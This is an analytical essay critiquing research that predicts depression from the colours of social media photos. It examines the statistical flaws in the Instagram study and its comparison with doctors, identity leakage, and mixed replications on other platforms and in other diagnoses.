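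If the software gave grey pixels a hue of 0, an increase in black-and-white photos after diagnosis would explain both changes. That would fit the idea that people used gloomy pictures to express a diagnosis they knew about, which was the concern behind the second analysis. But photos from after a diagnosis are also more recent, and people's cameras and habits change over the years. The averages aren't enough to tell these explanations apart, but they do show that the pre-diagnosis analysis supports "darker" and "bluer" better than "greyer".

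### Did the darker photos look sadder?

If colour reflects mood, people might find the darker and greyer photos sadder. Reece and Danforth tested this by asking other Mechanical Turk workers to rate 13,184 of the photos from 0 to 5 for how happy, sad, likable and interesting they seemed. At least three people rated each photo, without knowing that it came from Instagram or anything about who had posted it. For depressed participants, the researchers chose photos from around the time of diagnosis.

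Human raters scored the depressed group's photos as sadder on average (0.84 against 0.76) and less happy (2.30 against 2.51), gaps of about 0.14 and 0.20 standard deviations. According to the article's abstract, the human ratings were weaker predictors than the computed measures. But both gaps are larger than any of the three colour gaps in the full data, though they come from a smaller selection of photos.

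How sad people rated a photo was almost unrelated to its colour or brightness. Sadness ratings had a correlation of −0.02 with hue, −0.07 with saturation and −0.04 with brightness, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. Disagreement between raters may partly explain these weak correlations, because noisy ratings make any relationship look weaker. The correlation between two people's sadness ratings of the same photo was only 0.19. But a standard correction for this noise would strengthen the largest of the three correlations only to about −0.11.

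So the colour measures were not a proxy for how sad the photos looked. Reece and Danforth suggest that the computed measures and the human ratings contain different information about depression. They may be right, but the result also removes one reason to trust the colour measures. If dark photos had looked sad to other people, there would be a plausible link between low mood and low brightness. Without that link, the brightness gap could just as easily come from evening photos, older phones or a favourite filter.

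### Better than a doctor?

To test how well the nine measures predicted depression, the researchers trained a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. Each tree sorts user-days with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether brightness is below 0.5, and the trees then vote. The forest had 1,200 trees according to the preprint but 100 according to the published article, and 100 is not among the options the researchers list as having tried. They trained the forest on a random 70% of the user-days and tested it on the other 30%, so the same person's days could appear in both parts. They averaged the scores over five such runs.

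The forest flagged 69.7% of the depressed user-days and correctly left 47.8% of the healthy ones unflagged. Because 53.5% of user-days came from depressed people, its overall accuracy was 0.535 × 0.697 + 0.465 × 0.478, or about 60%. A program that ignored the photos and always predicted "depressed" would be right 53.5% of the time. Its F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, would be 0.70, compared with 0.65 for the forest. In the pre-diagnosis analysis, the forest's accuracy works out to about 64%, compared with 62% for always predicting "healthy".

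The article took its benchmark figures for general practitioners from *Clinical diagnosis of depression in primary care*, a meta-analysis by Mitchell, Vaze and Rao (2009). The meta-analysis found 118 studies and pooled the 41 that had checked doctors' judgements against structured or semi-structured interviews. In the 19 studies that measured both missed cases and false positives, doctors recognised 50.1% of patients with depression and correctly ruled it out in 81.3% of the others. Their precision was 42%.

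The text of the Instagram article mistakenly gives that 42% as the doctors' recall, which is why the earlier calculation put their precision at only 38%. The article's results table correctly lists 42% as their precision, compared with 60% for the random forest.

But the two figures come from populations with very different base rates. By design, roughly half of the Instagram participants had depression, compared with 21.9% of the doctors' patients. To put them on equal terms, imagine 1,000 cases of which 219 are depressed:

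- The forest flags 69.7% of the 219 depressed cases, or about 153, and 52.2% of the 781 healthy ones, or about 408. Its precision is 153/561, or 27%.
- The doctors flag about 110 depressed patients and 146 healthy ones. Their precision is 110/256, or 43%, which matches the published 42% apart from small differences in how the studies were pooled.

So the apparent lead of 18 percentage points becomes a deficit of about 15. The forest identifies more of the depressed cases, 153 against 110, but it also produces 262 more false alarms.

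The pre-diagnosis forest looks more cautious, but it loses its advantage too:

| | Forest, all photos | Forest, before diagnosis | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| Specificity | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Base rate in the data | 53.5% | 38% | 21.9% |
| Precision as reported | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Precision at a base rate of 21.9% | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.42 |

The likelihood ratio is the share of depressed cases flagged divided by the share of healthy cases flagged. It shows how much a flag multiplies the odds of depression, and it does not depend directly on the base rate. The ratio is about 1.3 for the forest trained on all photos, 1.9 for the pre-diagnosis forest and 2.7 for the doctors. A doctor's positive judgement was therefore stronger evidence of depression than a flag from either forest.

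Reece and Danforth argue that the pre-diagnosis scores probably understate what the method can do, because that forest had less data to learn from. More data might well help, but much of the drop in recall from 0.70 to 0.32 may reflect the smaller share of depressed user-days in training, which makes "healthy" the safer prediction. A developer could also move the cut-off to trade recall against false alarms, and a single pair of scores does not show how the forest would perform at other cut-offs.

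The scores also count different things. The doctors judged patients, whereas the forest classified user-days and could label the same person depressed on Monday and healthy on Tuesday. Combining many days might classify each person more accurately, or it might repeat the same mistake about someone who always posts dark photos. The reported scores do not show which would happen.

The researchers were more careful about the comparison outside the abstract. In a note to the article, they call it an informal benchmark and accept that comparing such scores is not statistically robust. They preferred it to a comparison with a naive model that always gives the most common answer, because they wanted a realistic context. In Central Florida Public Media's *Instagramming In Black And White?* (2016), Reece described the pre-diagnosis precision as a 25 percent improvement on doctors' rates, but also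 said, "You can't even really compare the two in a formal sense." Doctors see the general population, not only Instagram users, and they do not have to sort everyone into depressed or healthy. Danforth told IFLScience that the study was "not yet a diagnostic test, not by a long shot".

The article also warns against applying the results to depressed people in general. The survey did not distinguish between types of depression or account for other conditions that often accompany it, so the findings could come from one subgroup. All the depressed participants had received a diagnosis, and people who seek one tend to be better informed about mental health, feel less stigma and have more social support than those who don't. Screening is mainly meant for people without a diagnosis, but the study included no undiagnosed people who were known to be depressed.

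## Were the darker, greyer photos a sign of depression or of something else?

Reece and Danforth had reasons to look at colour. Psychologists had reported that depressed people describe their mood as grey, and eye researchers had found that depressed people's retinas respond less to contrast. If depression changes the colours people choose or see, it could also change the photos they post, which would make greyness a marker of depression. But the two groups in the Instagram study also differed in ways that may have had nothing to do with depression, and the colour gaps between them were so small that even minor differences of this kind could have contributed to them.

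### Grey as the colour of a mood

*Instagram photos reveal predictive markers of depression* cites *The Manchester Color Wheel* by Carruthers, Morris and colleagues (2010) for the claim that depressed people prefer darker, greyer colours. Carruthers and colleagues printed 38 colours in a circle and showed them to 105 healthy, 108 anxious and 110 depressed people. Each person named a favourite colour, a colour they felt drawn to and, if they could, a colour that matched their mood over the past few months.

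Among depressed participants, 79% could name a colour for their mood, compared with 39% of healthy participants. Depressed people most often chose a grey, and healthy people a yellow. The researchers also asked 204 other healthy volunteers which colours they associated with good and bad moods. By one classification based on those answers, 57% of depressed participants (63 of 110) chose a negative colour for their mood, compared with 7% of healthy participants (7 of 105).

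The other two questions showed no such difference. In all the groups, people most often felt drawn to yellow and named blue as their favourite, and almost nobody's favourite was grey. So the study does not support the claim that the Instagram article cites it for. Depressed people used grey to describe how they felt, and some explained that life seemed colourless or monotonous, but they didn't like grey any more than other people did.

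This could still lead to greyer photos. Someone who thinks of their mood as grey might use Inkwell, the black-and-white filter, to express it. Such photos should change with the person's mood, and the colour people pick for their mood can change within hours. In *The Manchester Color Wheel*, Carruthers, Magee and colleagues (2012) gave the test to 620 secondary school pupils. When asked to pick a colour for their current mood, 18 of 35 pupils with high depression scores chose a negative one, compared with 73 of 460 pupils with normal scores.

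At one school, 67 pupils picked a mood colour at 9 am and again at 3 pm the same day, with an hour of sport in between. The number choosing a negative colour fell from 22 to 10. Among 25 pupils who had ordinary lessons, it rose from 9 to 10. The school assigned whole classes to the activities, so other differences between the classes may have contributed. If people choose photos as they choose mood colours, researchers would need to measure their mood repeatedly to detect the link, but the Instagram study measured it once.

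### Does the world look greyer?

Depression might also change how colours look. According to the Instagram article, Barrick, Taylor and Correa (2002) found that people who identified more with depression were more likely to perceive their surroundings as grey or lacking in colour. The title of their paper, *Color sensitivity and mood disorders: biology or metaphor?*, raises the possibility that a person who calls the world grey is describing a mood.

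Measuring the eye directly avoids this ambiguity. In a pattern electroretinogram, a person watches a checkerboard whose black and white squares keep swapping places, while electrodes at the eye record the retina's electrical response. The response grows as the contrast between the squares increases, and the rate of that growth is called the contrast gain. *Seeing gray when feeling blue?* (2010), by Emanuel Bubl and colleagues, compared 40 patients with major depression with 40 healthy people. The patients' contrast gain was about half that of the healthy people, whether or not they took medication, and it was lower in patients with more severe depression.

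A cut-off on this measure correctly identified 77.5% of the patients and 92.5% of the healthy people. Both figures are higher than the Instagram random forest's 69.7% and 47.8%, but the researchers calculated them on the same 80 people they used to study the measure, which tends to make a test look more accurate than it is.

Later results are mixed. *Replication of Reduced Pattern Electroretinogram Amplitudes in Depression With Improved Recording Parameters* (Friedel, Tebartz van Elst and colleagues, 2021) lists a follow-up of only 14 patients, in which contrast gain returned to normal in the 10 who had recovered. It also lists a study by Fam and colleagues that compared 20 patients with 20 healthy people and found normal contrast gain in the patients.

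Friedel and colleagues, whose team included Bubl, then ran their own experiment with 12 patients and 12 healthy people. At the faster of two speeds, the patients' retinal responses were about 25% weaker for the finest checkerboard and 15% weaker for the coarsest. Only the results for the finest checkerboard remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The experiment measured responses at only one high contrast, so it could not replicate the contrast-gain result.

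The evidence is more consistent in tests where people report what they can see. Fam and colleagues found reduced contrast sensitivity in their patients despite the normal retinal responses. Friedel, Tebartz van Elst and colleagues (2024), in *Reduced contrast sensitivity, pattern electroretinogram ratio, and diminished a-wave amplitude*, asked 30 depressed and 42 healthy people to find the gap in a faint ring. The typical patient's sensitivity was 0.18 lower on a logarithmic scale, so the ring needed about 50% more contrast for the patient to see the gap.

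Some changes in vision linked to depression could preserve contrast. A busy, high-contrast background normally makes a pattern in front of it look fainter. *Alterations in center-surround contrast suppression in patients with major depressive disorder* found that this effect was 45% weaker in 21 patients than in 23 healthy people when the pattern was fine and the background contrast high, so the pattern would look less faint to the patients.

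Even if people with depression were reliably less sensitive to contrast, that would not be enough to predict greyer photos. The checkerboards were black and white, so they tested sensitivity to contrast, not to colour saturation. The Instagram study measured average brightness and saturation, and a photo that is dark on average can have high or low contrast.

Seeing less contrast also would not explain the greyer photos. A person who sees less contrast in a street will also see less in a photo of that street, so an unedited photo would look right to them. If they edited it to restore the contrast they remembered, they would increase its contrast. Expecting greyer photos is a mistake psychologists call the El Greco fallacy, after a painter whose elongated figures some people blamed on his eyesight, even though if he had seen everything stretched, he would have seen his canvas stretched too.

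### The retracted study of sadness and blue

In a widely reported 2015 experiment, published in *Psychological Science*, Christopher Thorstenson and colleagues seemed to show that sadness impairs colour perception. They made some participants feel sad and others amused or neutral, according to PsyPost's *Feeling blue and seeing blue* (2015). The sad participants were less accurate at identifying colours on the blue-yellow axis. Thorstenson suggested to Northeast Indiana Public Radio (2015) that sadness might interfere with contrast sensitivity, which would affect colour judgements.

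The researchers retracted the paper that November. They had concluded that sadness affected blue-yellow judgements but not red-green ones, without testing whether the two effects differed. The blue-yellow scores in their second experiment also had an irregular pattern.

The missing test matters because one effect can be significant and another not, even when the two are similar. Suppose sadness lowered blue-yellow accuracy by 10 points and red-green accuracy by 6, each with a standard error of 4. The first effect is 2.5 standard errors from zero, which usually counts as significant, while the second is only 1.5, which does not. But the effects differ by just 4 points, and if the two estimates are independent, the standard error of that difference is √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7. There is therefore little evidence that sadness affects one axis more than the other.

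After the retraction, the experiment is no longer evidence that sadness changes colour perception, though sadness might still have that effect. Even if the result had held up, it would have been weak evidence about Instagram photos, because seeing a colour accurately is different from liking it or posting a picture that contains it. What someone posts also depends on where they went that day, who will see the picture and which filters the app offers.

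### Other differences between the groups

Psychological research therefore suggests that darker, greyer photos could be a real sign of depression, but it doesn't show that the Instagram study found one. The differences in photo colour might instead come from other differences between the depressed and healthy participants.

Gender is an obvious alternative explanation. Reece and Danforth recorded it only for the healthy group, 65% of whom were women, so they could not adjust for it. But gender would need a large effect to explain the 0.009 gap in saturation by itself. If 80% of the depressed participants were women, the groups would differ by 15 percentage points. Women's photos would then have to be less saturated than men's by about 0.06 (0.009/0.15), almost seven times the gap between the groups. *Utilizing Instagram Data to Identify Usage Patterns Associated With Schizophrenia Spectrum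 Disorders* (Hänsel, Lin and colleagues, 2021) found no effect of sex on the colours in 68 people's photos, but a sample that small could miss a modest effect.

Gender could contribute alongside other factors, such as age, income, working hours or local weather. Reece and Danforth recorded age for both groups, but their regression included only the nine measures of photos and activity, so it did not adjust for the two-year difference in average age either.

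Depressed and healthy participants were also recruited through separate surveys. The survey for healthy participants served three other studies as well and included questions about pregnancy, post-traumatic stress disorder and cancer. The survey for depressed participants included questions about their first diagnosis and their social media use at that time. People who volunteer for a survey about their depression may be unusually willing to express it online. Refusals could add to this effect, since 43% of the people who began a survey would not share their Instagram data. If people with gloomy feeds were more willing to share them in one group than in the other, the sample could show a colour gap that doesn't exist among Instagram users in general. The article doesn't report refusal rates separately for the two groups.

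The age of the photos may matter more than the age of the people. The pre-diagnosis analysis left out the depressed group's later photos but kept the healthy group's, so the depressed group's photos were probably older on average.

The figures for likes suggest that time had a strong effect. Depressed participants received an average of 12.7 likes per user-day before diagnosis and, as the study's averages imply, about 20.1 afterwards, more than the healthy group's 18.9. Depression is unlikely to explain that increase. Accounts tend to gain followers as they get older, and Instagram was growing quickly. The study may therefore have found fewer likes among depressed people mainly because more of their photos were old.

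Photo colours could also have changed over the same years. Depressed participants used a filter on about 48% of their photos before diagnosis and 40% afterwards. The higher hue in their pre-diagnosis photos might partly reflect when they took them. The researchers could check this by comparing photos that the two groups posted in the same months.

### Recognising the person instead of the illness

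These differences could affect any comparison between the groups. The random forest's score has an additional problem because of how the researchers tested it.

The researchers split the user-days at random, 70% for training and the rest for testing, and do not report keeping each person's days together in one set. The average participant contributed 149 user-days, so about 104 would go into the training data and 45 into the test data. The random forest could then learn what one depressed person's days look like and recognise more of them in the test. Having the same people in both sets is called **identity leakage**, and it inflates test scores.

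The forest could recognise individual users without their names. Someone with a large following might get 300 likes on most days, and someone else might post only black-and-white pictures. In the preprint's best-performing settings, the trees had no depth limit and their final branches could contain a single user-day, so they could learn very specific combinations of likes and colour. A rule such as "about 300 likes and low saturation means depressed" could describe one person and be useless for anyone else.

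Reece and Danforth avoided a related kind of leakage. They trained a new forest to classify the pre-diagnosis photos, because the training data for the all-photos forest already included many of them. But a random split of the pre-diagnosis user-days could still put the same person in both the training and test sets.

Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, compared splitting data by record with splitting it by person. Splitting by record often greatly overstated how well a model would do on new people. Almost half of the studies they reviewed, which used phones or wearable sensors to predict clinical outcomes, had split their data this way. The remedy, as the title suggests, is to test a model in the way people will use it. A depression screening tool would be used on new people, so each person's days should all go into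 either the training data or the test data.

How much leakage would the Instagram result need? Suppose the nine measures contained no information about depression, but the forest could recognise the owner of some user-days and remember that person's label. It would be right on all of those days. On the others, it could answer "depressed" every time and be right 53.5% of the time. If it recognised 13% of user-days, its accuracy would be

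0.13 × 1 + 0.87 × 0.535 = 0.595

or about 60%, the accuracy the real forest achieved. Recognising roughly one user-day in eight would therefore be enough. The real forest did not work exactly like this, since it also labelled many days "healthy", but the calculation shows how little leakage could produce its small advantage.

Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019) proposed a way to measure the problem in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*. For the Instagram data, the test would work like this:

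1. Take the 71 "depressed" and 95 "healthy" labels and deal them out at random to the 166 people. Each person's user-days all get that person's new label.
2. Split the user-days at random, as before, and train a new forest.
3. Measure its score on the test data, then repeat the whole procedure many times.

The shuffled labels have nothing to do with depression, so forests trained on them could beat chance consistently only by recognising people. If these forests typically did as well as the original forest, the original's score would be no evidence that photos reveal depression. If the original did clearly better, it would have learned something that depressed participants had in common, although that could still be a confounder such as age. Chaibub Neto and colleagues applied their method to several real health datasets and concluded that models' recognition of individuals was a serious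 problem.

The forest trained on Instagram photos was right only about 60% of the time. That is good evidence against large-scale leakage, because a model that can easily recognise people may classify nearly everything correctly. Nine averages from one or two photos are also a poor way to identify someone, since most people post both bright and dark pictures. But the forest was only six percentage points better than labelling everything "depressed", which leaves little for depression to explain. Without a split by person, there is no way to know how much of that lead would remain.

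### 166 people or 24,713 cases?

The regression had no training and test split, so identity leakage did not affect it, but it treated every user-day as an independent case. Guntuku and colleagues criticise the study for grouping photos by day instead of by participant, even though a questionnaire had measured each person's depression only once.

Measuring the height of one Dutch person and one Italian person 10,000 times each would show very precisely which of the two is taller, but it would provide almost no evidence about whether Dutch people are taller than Italians. Photos vary more than repeated height measurements, so each extra user-day adds some information, but much less than a new person would.

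A rough check is possible for saturation, where the gap between the groups was 0.009. If all user-days were independent, the standard error of that gap would be about 0.002, so the gap would be 4.5 standard errors from zero. Allowing for repeated photos from the same people requires knowing how much average saturation varies from person to person. The Instagram study does not report this, but Hänsel and colleagues do for their own participants. Their standard deviations were 9.88 for healthy people and 13.53 for people with schizophrenia spectrum disorders, on a scale from 0 to 255. Combined, they give 11.8, or about 0.046 on the Instagram study's scale from 0 to 1.

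With 71 depressed and 95 healthy people, the standard error is then

0.046 × √(1/71 + 1/95) ≈ 0.007

so the observed gap is only about 1.2 standard errors. A gap at least this large, in either direction, would appear by chance about one time in five.

Even this may be too generous, because it assumes that everyone posted equally often. The study averaged over user-days, so people who posted on many days counted more. A standard correction divides the number of people by 1 + *c*², where *c* is the standard deviation of posts per person divided by the mean. For the depressed group, *c* is 441/349, or 1.26, so its 71 members carry about as much information as 27 equally active people. For the healthy group, *c* is 348/201, or 1.73, so its 95 members carry about as much information as 24.

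| Assumption | Standard error | Saturation gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 24,713 independent user-days | 0.002 | 4.5 |
| 166 equally active people | 0.007 | 1.2 |
| 166 people with unequal activity | 0.013 | 0.7 |

Frequent users often post several photos on one day, so user-days are probably spread a little more evenly than posts, and the most realistic answer may lie between the last two rows. By the same method, the brightness gap is about 1.3 standard errors if people are equally active, compared with more than six if every user-day is independent.

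These checks are rough, partly because the borrowed spread comes from a different study of 68 people, half of whom had a serious mental illness. But using only the healthy participants' smaller spread raises the saturation figure to only 1.5 standard errors, still assuming equal activity. The calculation also tests the raw gap between the groups, not the regression weights, which account for the other measures. The researchers could test the weights properly by fitting a regression that gives each person their own baseline.

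The check also doesn't show that depression has no effect on saturation. With a standard error of 0.007, the data are consistent with a true gap of zero, but also with one more than twice as large as the study observed. A study of 166 people is too small to measure such a slight difference reliably, however many photos they post.

### Telling a marker from a shortcut

Following the same people over time would give better evidence about the cause of the gap than adding participants, which would only make the estimate of its size more precise. If depression makes photos darker, a person's photos should darken as an episode begins and brighten as they recover. Gender, taste and other stable traits cannot explain such a change, because each person is compared with themselves. The small follow-up of retinal contrast gain took this approach, comparing patients before and after recovery. A photo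 study would need regular symptom questionnaires. It would also need healthy people's photos from the same months, because some people's depression gets worse in winter, when shorter days may make anyone's photos darker.

A marker of depression should also distinguish it from other conditions. *Retinal Contrast Transfer Functions in Adults with and without ADHD* found no reduction in retinal contrast gain in people with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, which is some evidence that a reduction is specific to depression. But Friedel and colleagues note that Parkinson's disease and schizophrenia also alter visual processing. Photo colour has a similar problem, because Hänsel and colleagues found less saturated photos in people with schizophrenia spectrum disorders. Greyness might then be a sign of mental illness in general, or of something that often accompanies it, such as medication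 or time spent indoors. It could still help identify people who need support, but a model should not label them "depressed" because their photos are grey.

Finally, the colour gap should remain when researchers compare depressed and healthy people of the same age, gender and background who use similar phones. But if depression makes photos darker by keeping people at home, also matching participants on how often they go out would remove part of the effect the researchers want to measure.

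## Do the same colour cues appear in other groups, platforms and diagnoses?

If depression changes the colours of people's photos, the same changes should appear in people outside the Instagram study. Researchers have since studied Twitter users, students in Brazil, young adults in Mexico and patients with schizophrenia. Several of these studies found less vivid photos, but one found more vivid ones, and the highest correlations come from Twitter users whose depression researchers had not measured directly.

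### Greyscale pictures on Twitter

Guntuku and colleagues studied two groups of Twitter users. The larger group included 3,498 people who had posted about 700,000 pictures. The researchers had no survey scores for this group, so they estimated each person's depression from the words in their tweets, excluding the text of tweets with pictures. The smaller group consisted of 560 people who had completed Beck's Depression Inventory, a standard questionnaire, and posted at least 20 pictures each.

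In the larger group, people with higher estimated depression posted more greyscale pictures, and their other pictures were darker and less saturated, with fewer hues. The table gives the correlations; those for depression are adjusted for age and gender.

| Image property | Estimated depression | Age | Being a woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of greyscale pictures | 0.30 | −0.24 | 0.16 |
| Saturation | −0.18 | 0.32 | −0.17 |
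| Brightness | −0.11 | −0.10 | −0.11 |
| Number of different hues | −0.23 | 0.06 | −0.15 |

The researchers removed greyscale pictures before they measured saturation, so black-and-white pictures cannot explain the lower saturation here, though they might in the Instagram study.

The brightness result is less secure. The researchers also calculated a "pleasure" score for each picture (0.69 × brightness + 0.22 × saturation). If brightness and saturation both fall as depression rises, this score must fall too. But they report that it rises slightly, with a correlation of 0.09. These results cannot all be right if the researchers used the formula they give.

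The greyscale measure may also capture images of text, not only gloomy photos. A picture counted as greyscale if no pixel had both a saturation above 0.2 and a brightness between 0.15 and 0.95. A screenshot of black text on a white background would meet that rule. People with higher estimated depression also posted more pictures containing text, so part of the strongest colour cue may come from screenshots and quotations.

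Guntuku and colleagues then trained a model to predict depression from 44 colour features and tested it on people who were not in its training data. In the larger group, its predictions correlated at 0.45 with the estimated scores. When they trained and tested the same kind of model on the survey group, the correlation was 0.07. Squaring these correlations shows that colour accounted for about 20% of the variation in scores in the larger group and 0.5% in the survey group. No individual image feature remained significantly associated with survey scores after correction for the number of tests.

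The researchers took this as a sign that such studies need larger samples. A small sample could explain why they missed a weak correlation, but not one as strong as 0.30. With 560 people, the standard error of a correlation is about 1/√557, or 0.04. A true correlation of 0.30 would be about seven standard errors from zero, so they would almost certainly have detected it in the survey group. They could easily have missed a true correlation of 0.10.

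### What an estimated label measures

The two groups differ mainly in where their labels came from. The larger group was labelled by a language model trained on Facebook posts. On Facebook, the model's estimates had a correlation of 0.32 with depression scores from a personality survey. On Twitter, where the researchers checked the model against the survey group, the correlation was only 0.12. They attribute the drop to differences in how people write on the two platforms. The Facebook and Twitter users also answered different questionnaires, which may have lowered the correlation further.

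This low correlation limits how much of the greyscale result depression can explain. Suppose greyscale pictures and the estimated scores go together only because depressed people post more greyscale pictures and also write in a recognisable way. The correlation between greyscale and the estimated scores is then a product:

(greyscale with depression) × (depression with estimated scores)

The second factor is 0.12, so the product could be at most 0.12, even if greyscale pictures matched people's survey scores perfectly and the first factor were 1. The observed correlation was 0.30, so most of it has to come from something else that people's words and pictures have in common.

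The 0.12 figure comes from a different group of Twitter users, and the model may have worked better in the larger group. But even with the Facebook figure of 0.32, greyscale pictures would need a correlation of 0.94 with depression to produce the result. The colour model still could not reach 0.45 through depression alone.

Words and pictures both reflect a person's age and gender. Saturation correlated more strongly with age than with estimated depression. The researchers adjusted the separate correlations for age and gender, but their colour model could still use colour to estimate someone's age and then predict the score typical of that age. In their results for profile pictures, demographic features estimated from the images predicted depression better (a correlation of 0.25) than facial expressions (0.17) or colour (0.08).

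A language model and an image model could also both be responding to a person's taste in music. Someone who likes melancholy songs may quote the lyrics and post black-and-white pictures without being depressed. The language model could give that person a high depression score, and the image model could then predict the score from the pictures.

Estimated labels have the advantage that researchers can apply them to thousands of people who never took a survey. Guntuku and colleagues argue that they are good enough to stand in for survey scores. They trained a model on the estimated labels and tested it on the survey group, where its predictions of depression had a correlation of 0.16 with survey scores. The best model trained on survey scores did about equally well, at 0.17. The estimated labels therefore contain some information about depression, but a correlation of 0.16 accounts for less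 than 3% of the variation in survey scores. The model that achieved it used measures of aesthetic quality, such as lighting and symmetry, rather than the basic colour features.

### Companies have "neurotic" photos too

A study of company accounts can serve as a check on labels estimated from text, though it was not designed as one, because a company cannot have a mood disorder. Kim (2024), in *Personality of organizational social media accounts*, collected about 57 recent Instagram posts from each of 108 startups and used an IBM service to estimate each account's personality from its captions. The estimates included neuroticism, the trait that covers anxiety and low mood. The depression scale that Guntuku and colleagues used to train their language model is part of a neuroticism scale.

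Company accounts with more neurotic captions posted brighter photos, with a correlation of 0.21, but their photos were not significantly less saturated. The Instagram depression study linked depression to darker photos, although there is little reason to expect companies and patients to match.

The correlation is about as large as the link between saturation and estimated depression on Twitter, but it cannot reflect anyone's illness because these accounts belong to companies. Accounts with higher neuroticism scores also posted more abstract images, and brightness varied less within each image. Plain graphics on pale backgrounds would have both properties, so the correlation may come from how some companies design and write their advertising.

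Chance is another possible explanation. Kim ran 240 tests, comparing 48 image features with five personality traits, and mentions no correction for multiple testing. About 12 tests would be expected to reach significance even if personality and photos were unrelated. Kim also found that a model using all the features could not predict neuroticism well, although it did better for the other four traits.

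### Students in Brazil

Questionnaires avoid the problems of labels estimated from text. For *See and Read*, Mann, Paes and Matsushima (2019) recruited 221 students from a university near Rio de Janeiro, who filled in Beck's questionnaire and gave access to their Instagram posts. Students who scored at least 20 out of 63, the start of the range for moderate symptoms, were labelled "depressed". About 60% reached that score, and the researchers suspected that students who felt depressed were more likely to volunteer.

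They used only posts from the 60, 212 or 365 days before the survey. For each student they calculated the mean, standard deviation and total of hue, saturation, brightness and the number of faces. In a linear model using these measures, higher saturation made a prediction of depression more likely, which contradicts the "greyer" finding from the Instagram depression study. As with the number of faces in that study, the weight on saturation does not prove that the depressed students' photos were more vivid on average. But if the same pattern held for other Brazilian students, a model trained on American users to treat vivid colours as a sign of health could make systematic mistakes about them.

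Mann and colleagues put all of each student's posts in either the training data or the test data, so their models could not gain from recognising individual students. The colour and face measures reached an F1 of 0.73, slightly below the 0.75 that a program would get by calling every student depressed (precision 0.60, recall 1).

However, a model with a low F1 can still provide real information. The researchers also tested a large neural network that another team had trained on 940 million Instagram images. Its F1 was only 0.72, but it found 67% of the depressed students with a precision of 77%. Among 1,000 similar students, it would correctly flag about 400 of the 597 with high depression scores and wrongly flag about 120 of the other 403. A flag would therefore multiply the odds of a high depression score by about 2.3. This was the best of several image networks, but the result suggests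 that photos can contain some information about depression in students the network has never seen. It does not show whether the network used colours, faces, places or something else.

### Young adults in Mexico

Of these studies, only one from northwest Mexico again found higher hue values. In *Young Adults' Instagram Posts and Depressive Moods*, Encinas-Monroy, Beltrán and colleagues followed 35 people who posted 325 photos over 32 days. Participants rated their emotions after each post, but the colour analysis relied instead on Beck's questionnaire, which they had filled in once at the start. It compared the 17 people who had minimal symptoms with the 18 whose symptoms were at least mild.

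The average hue, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.40 in the depressed group and 0.37 in the other. These are 144 and 133 degrees, both of which are green. The researchers described the depressed group's photos as slightly "bluer" and reported a p-value of 0.017 from a one-sided test for a difference in the expected direction. The usual two-sided test would give about 0.034.

The test also treated all 325 photos as independent, although each person posted about nine of them. If 10% of the variation in hue came from stable differences between people, a standard correction would reduce the test statistic from 2.13 to about 1.6, which would not be significant.

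Encinas-Monroy and colleagues also found that the time of posting differed between groups. People with severe symptoms posted half of their photos between 8 pm and 4 am. But the pattern does not follow the severity of depression:

| Symptoms | People | Photos | Posted at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 17 | 151 | 40% |
| Mild | 5 | 65 | 29% |
| Moderate | 7 | 53 | 21% |
| Severe | 6 | 56 | 50% |

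The severe group had only six people, so one or two who often posted at night could account for its high figure. Together, the 18 people with at least mild symptoms posted 33% of their photos at night, a smaller share than the people with minimal symptoms did.

The study's best classifiers combined text, image and timing features and were right 65% of the time. The researchers summarised 26 participants' posts over 16-day periods, which gave only 50 examples. Fourteen of the participants were in the depressed group, so always predicting "depressed" would be right about 54% of the time. The classifiers beat that baseline by five or six examples, and the researchers reported the best results from a search over many settings. Most participants probably contributed two examples each, and the researchers do not say whether both always stayed on the same side of the train-test split, so identity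 leakage could explain some of the lead.

Average brightness was among the most useful features in these classifiers, but hue was not. A neural network given only the images was right less than 60% of the time, even on its training images.

### Less saturated photos in schizophrenia

Among these studies, Hänsel and colleagues' had the most reliable labels, because clinicians had diagnosed all 34 patients with schizophrenia spectrum disorders. They matched the patients with 34 healthy volunteers of similar age, sex and race, and analysed 11,947 Instagram posts. They averaged the colours for each person first, so people who posted often did not count more than others.

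The patients' photos had an average saturation of 77.6 on a scale from 0 to 255, compared with 83.9 for the volunteers' photos (p = 0.033). On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap is 0.025, nearly three times the gap in the Instagram depression study. The patients' photos also scored lower on a separate measure of colourfulness (p = 0.005). They were somewhat darker, but neither brightness (p = 0.073) nor hue (p = 0.129) differed significantly.

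Low saturation, if it is a marker at all, is not specific to depression. A model trained only on data from depressed and healthy people would have no examples of other conditions linked to low saturation, so it could not learn to distinguish them from depression.

The finding is still tentative. Hänsel and colleagues tested 17 colour measures, so they could expect about one p-value below 0.05 by chance. They found only two, and neither would remain significant after a strict correction for 17 tests. The patients' images were also narrower on average (976 pixels compared with 1,017), possibly because the two groups used different phones. The researchers had no information about phones or filters and acknowledge that either could affect colour. The groups were imperfectly matched, since 15 of the patients were African American compared with seven of the volunteers, and skin tone affects the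 average colour of a selfie.

Average hue also depends a lot on how it is calculated. Hänsel and colleagues treated hue as an angle and found an average of about 62 degrees for volunteers, which is yellow, and about 51 degrees for patients, a slightly more orange yellow. The Instagram depression study used plain averages, and these were green.

Other results that Hänsel and colleagues review are just as mixed. On Facebook, people with mood disorders tended to post photos that were bluer and more yellow. On Twitter, users who said they were depressed had greyer profile pictures. But Instagram images with hashtags about mental illness were highly saturated. Hashtags are another label taken from text, and people add them to pictures they want others to find. Nobody checked whether the posters had a diagnosis, so this result does not directly contradict the others, but it shows that the colour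 cue can reverse depending on how researchers choose their "depressed" pictures.

### Photos that nobody posed for

People choose what to post, so the colours of posted photos partly reflect how they want to appear. *MoodCapture* (Nepal, Pillai and colleagues, 2024) avoided this by having an app take the photos. All 177 participants had been diagnosed with major depression in a clinical interview. The app asked them about their symptoms three times a day for 90 days. When they reached the question about feeling down, depressed or hopeless, the app took up to five photos with the phone's front camera. Participants had agreed to be photographed but did not know exactly when. The app collected over 125,000 photos.

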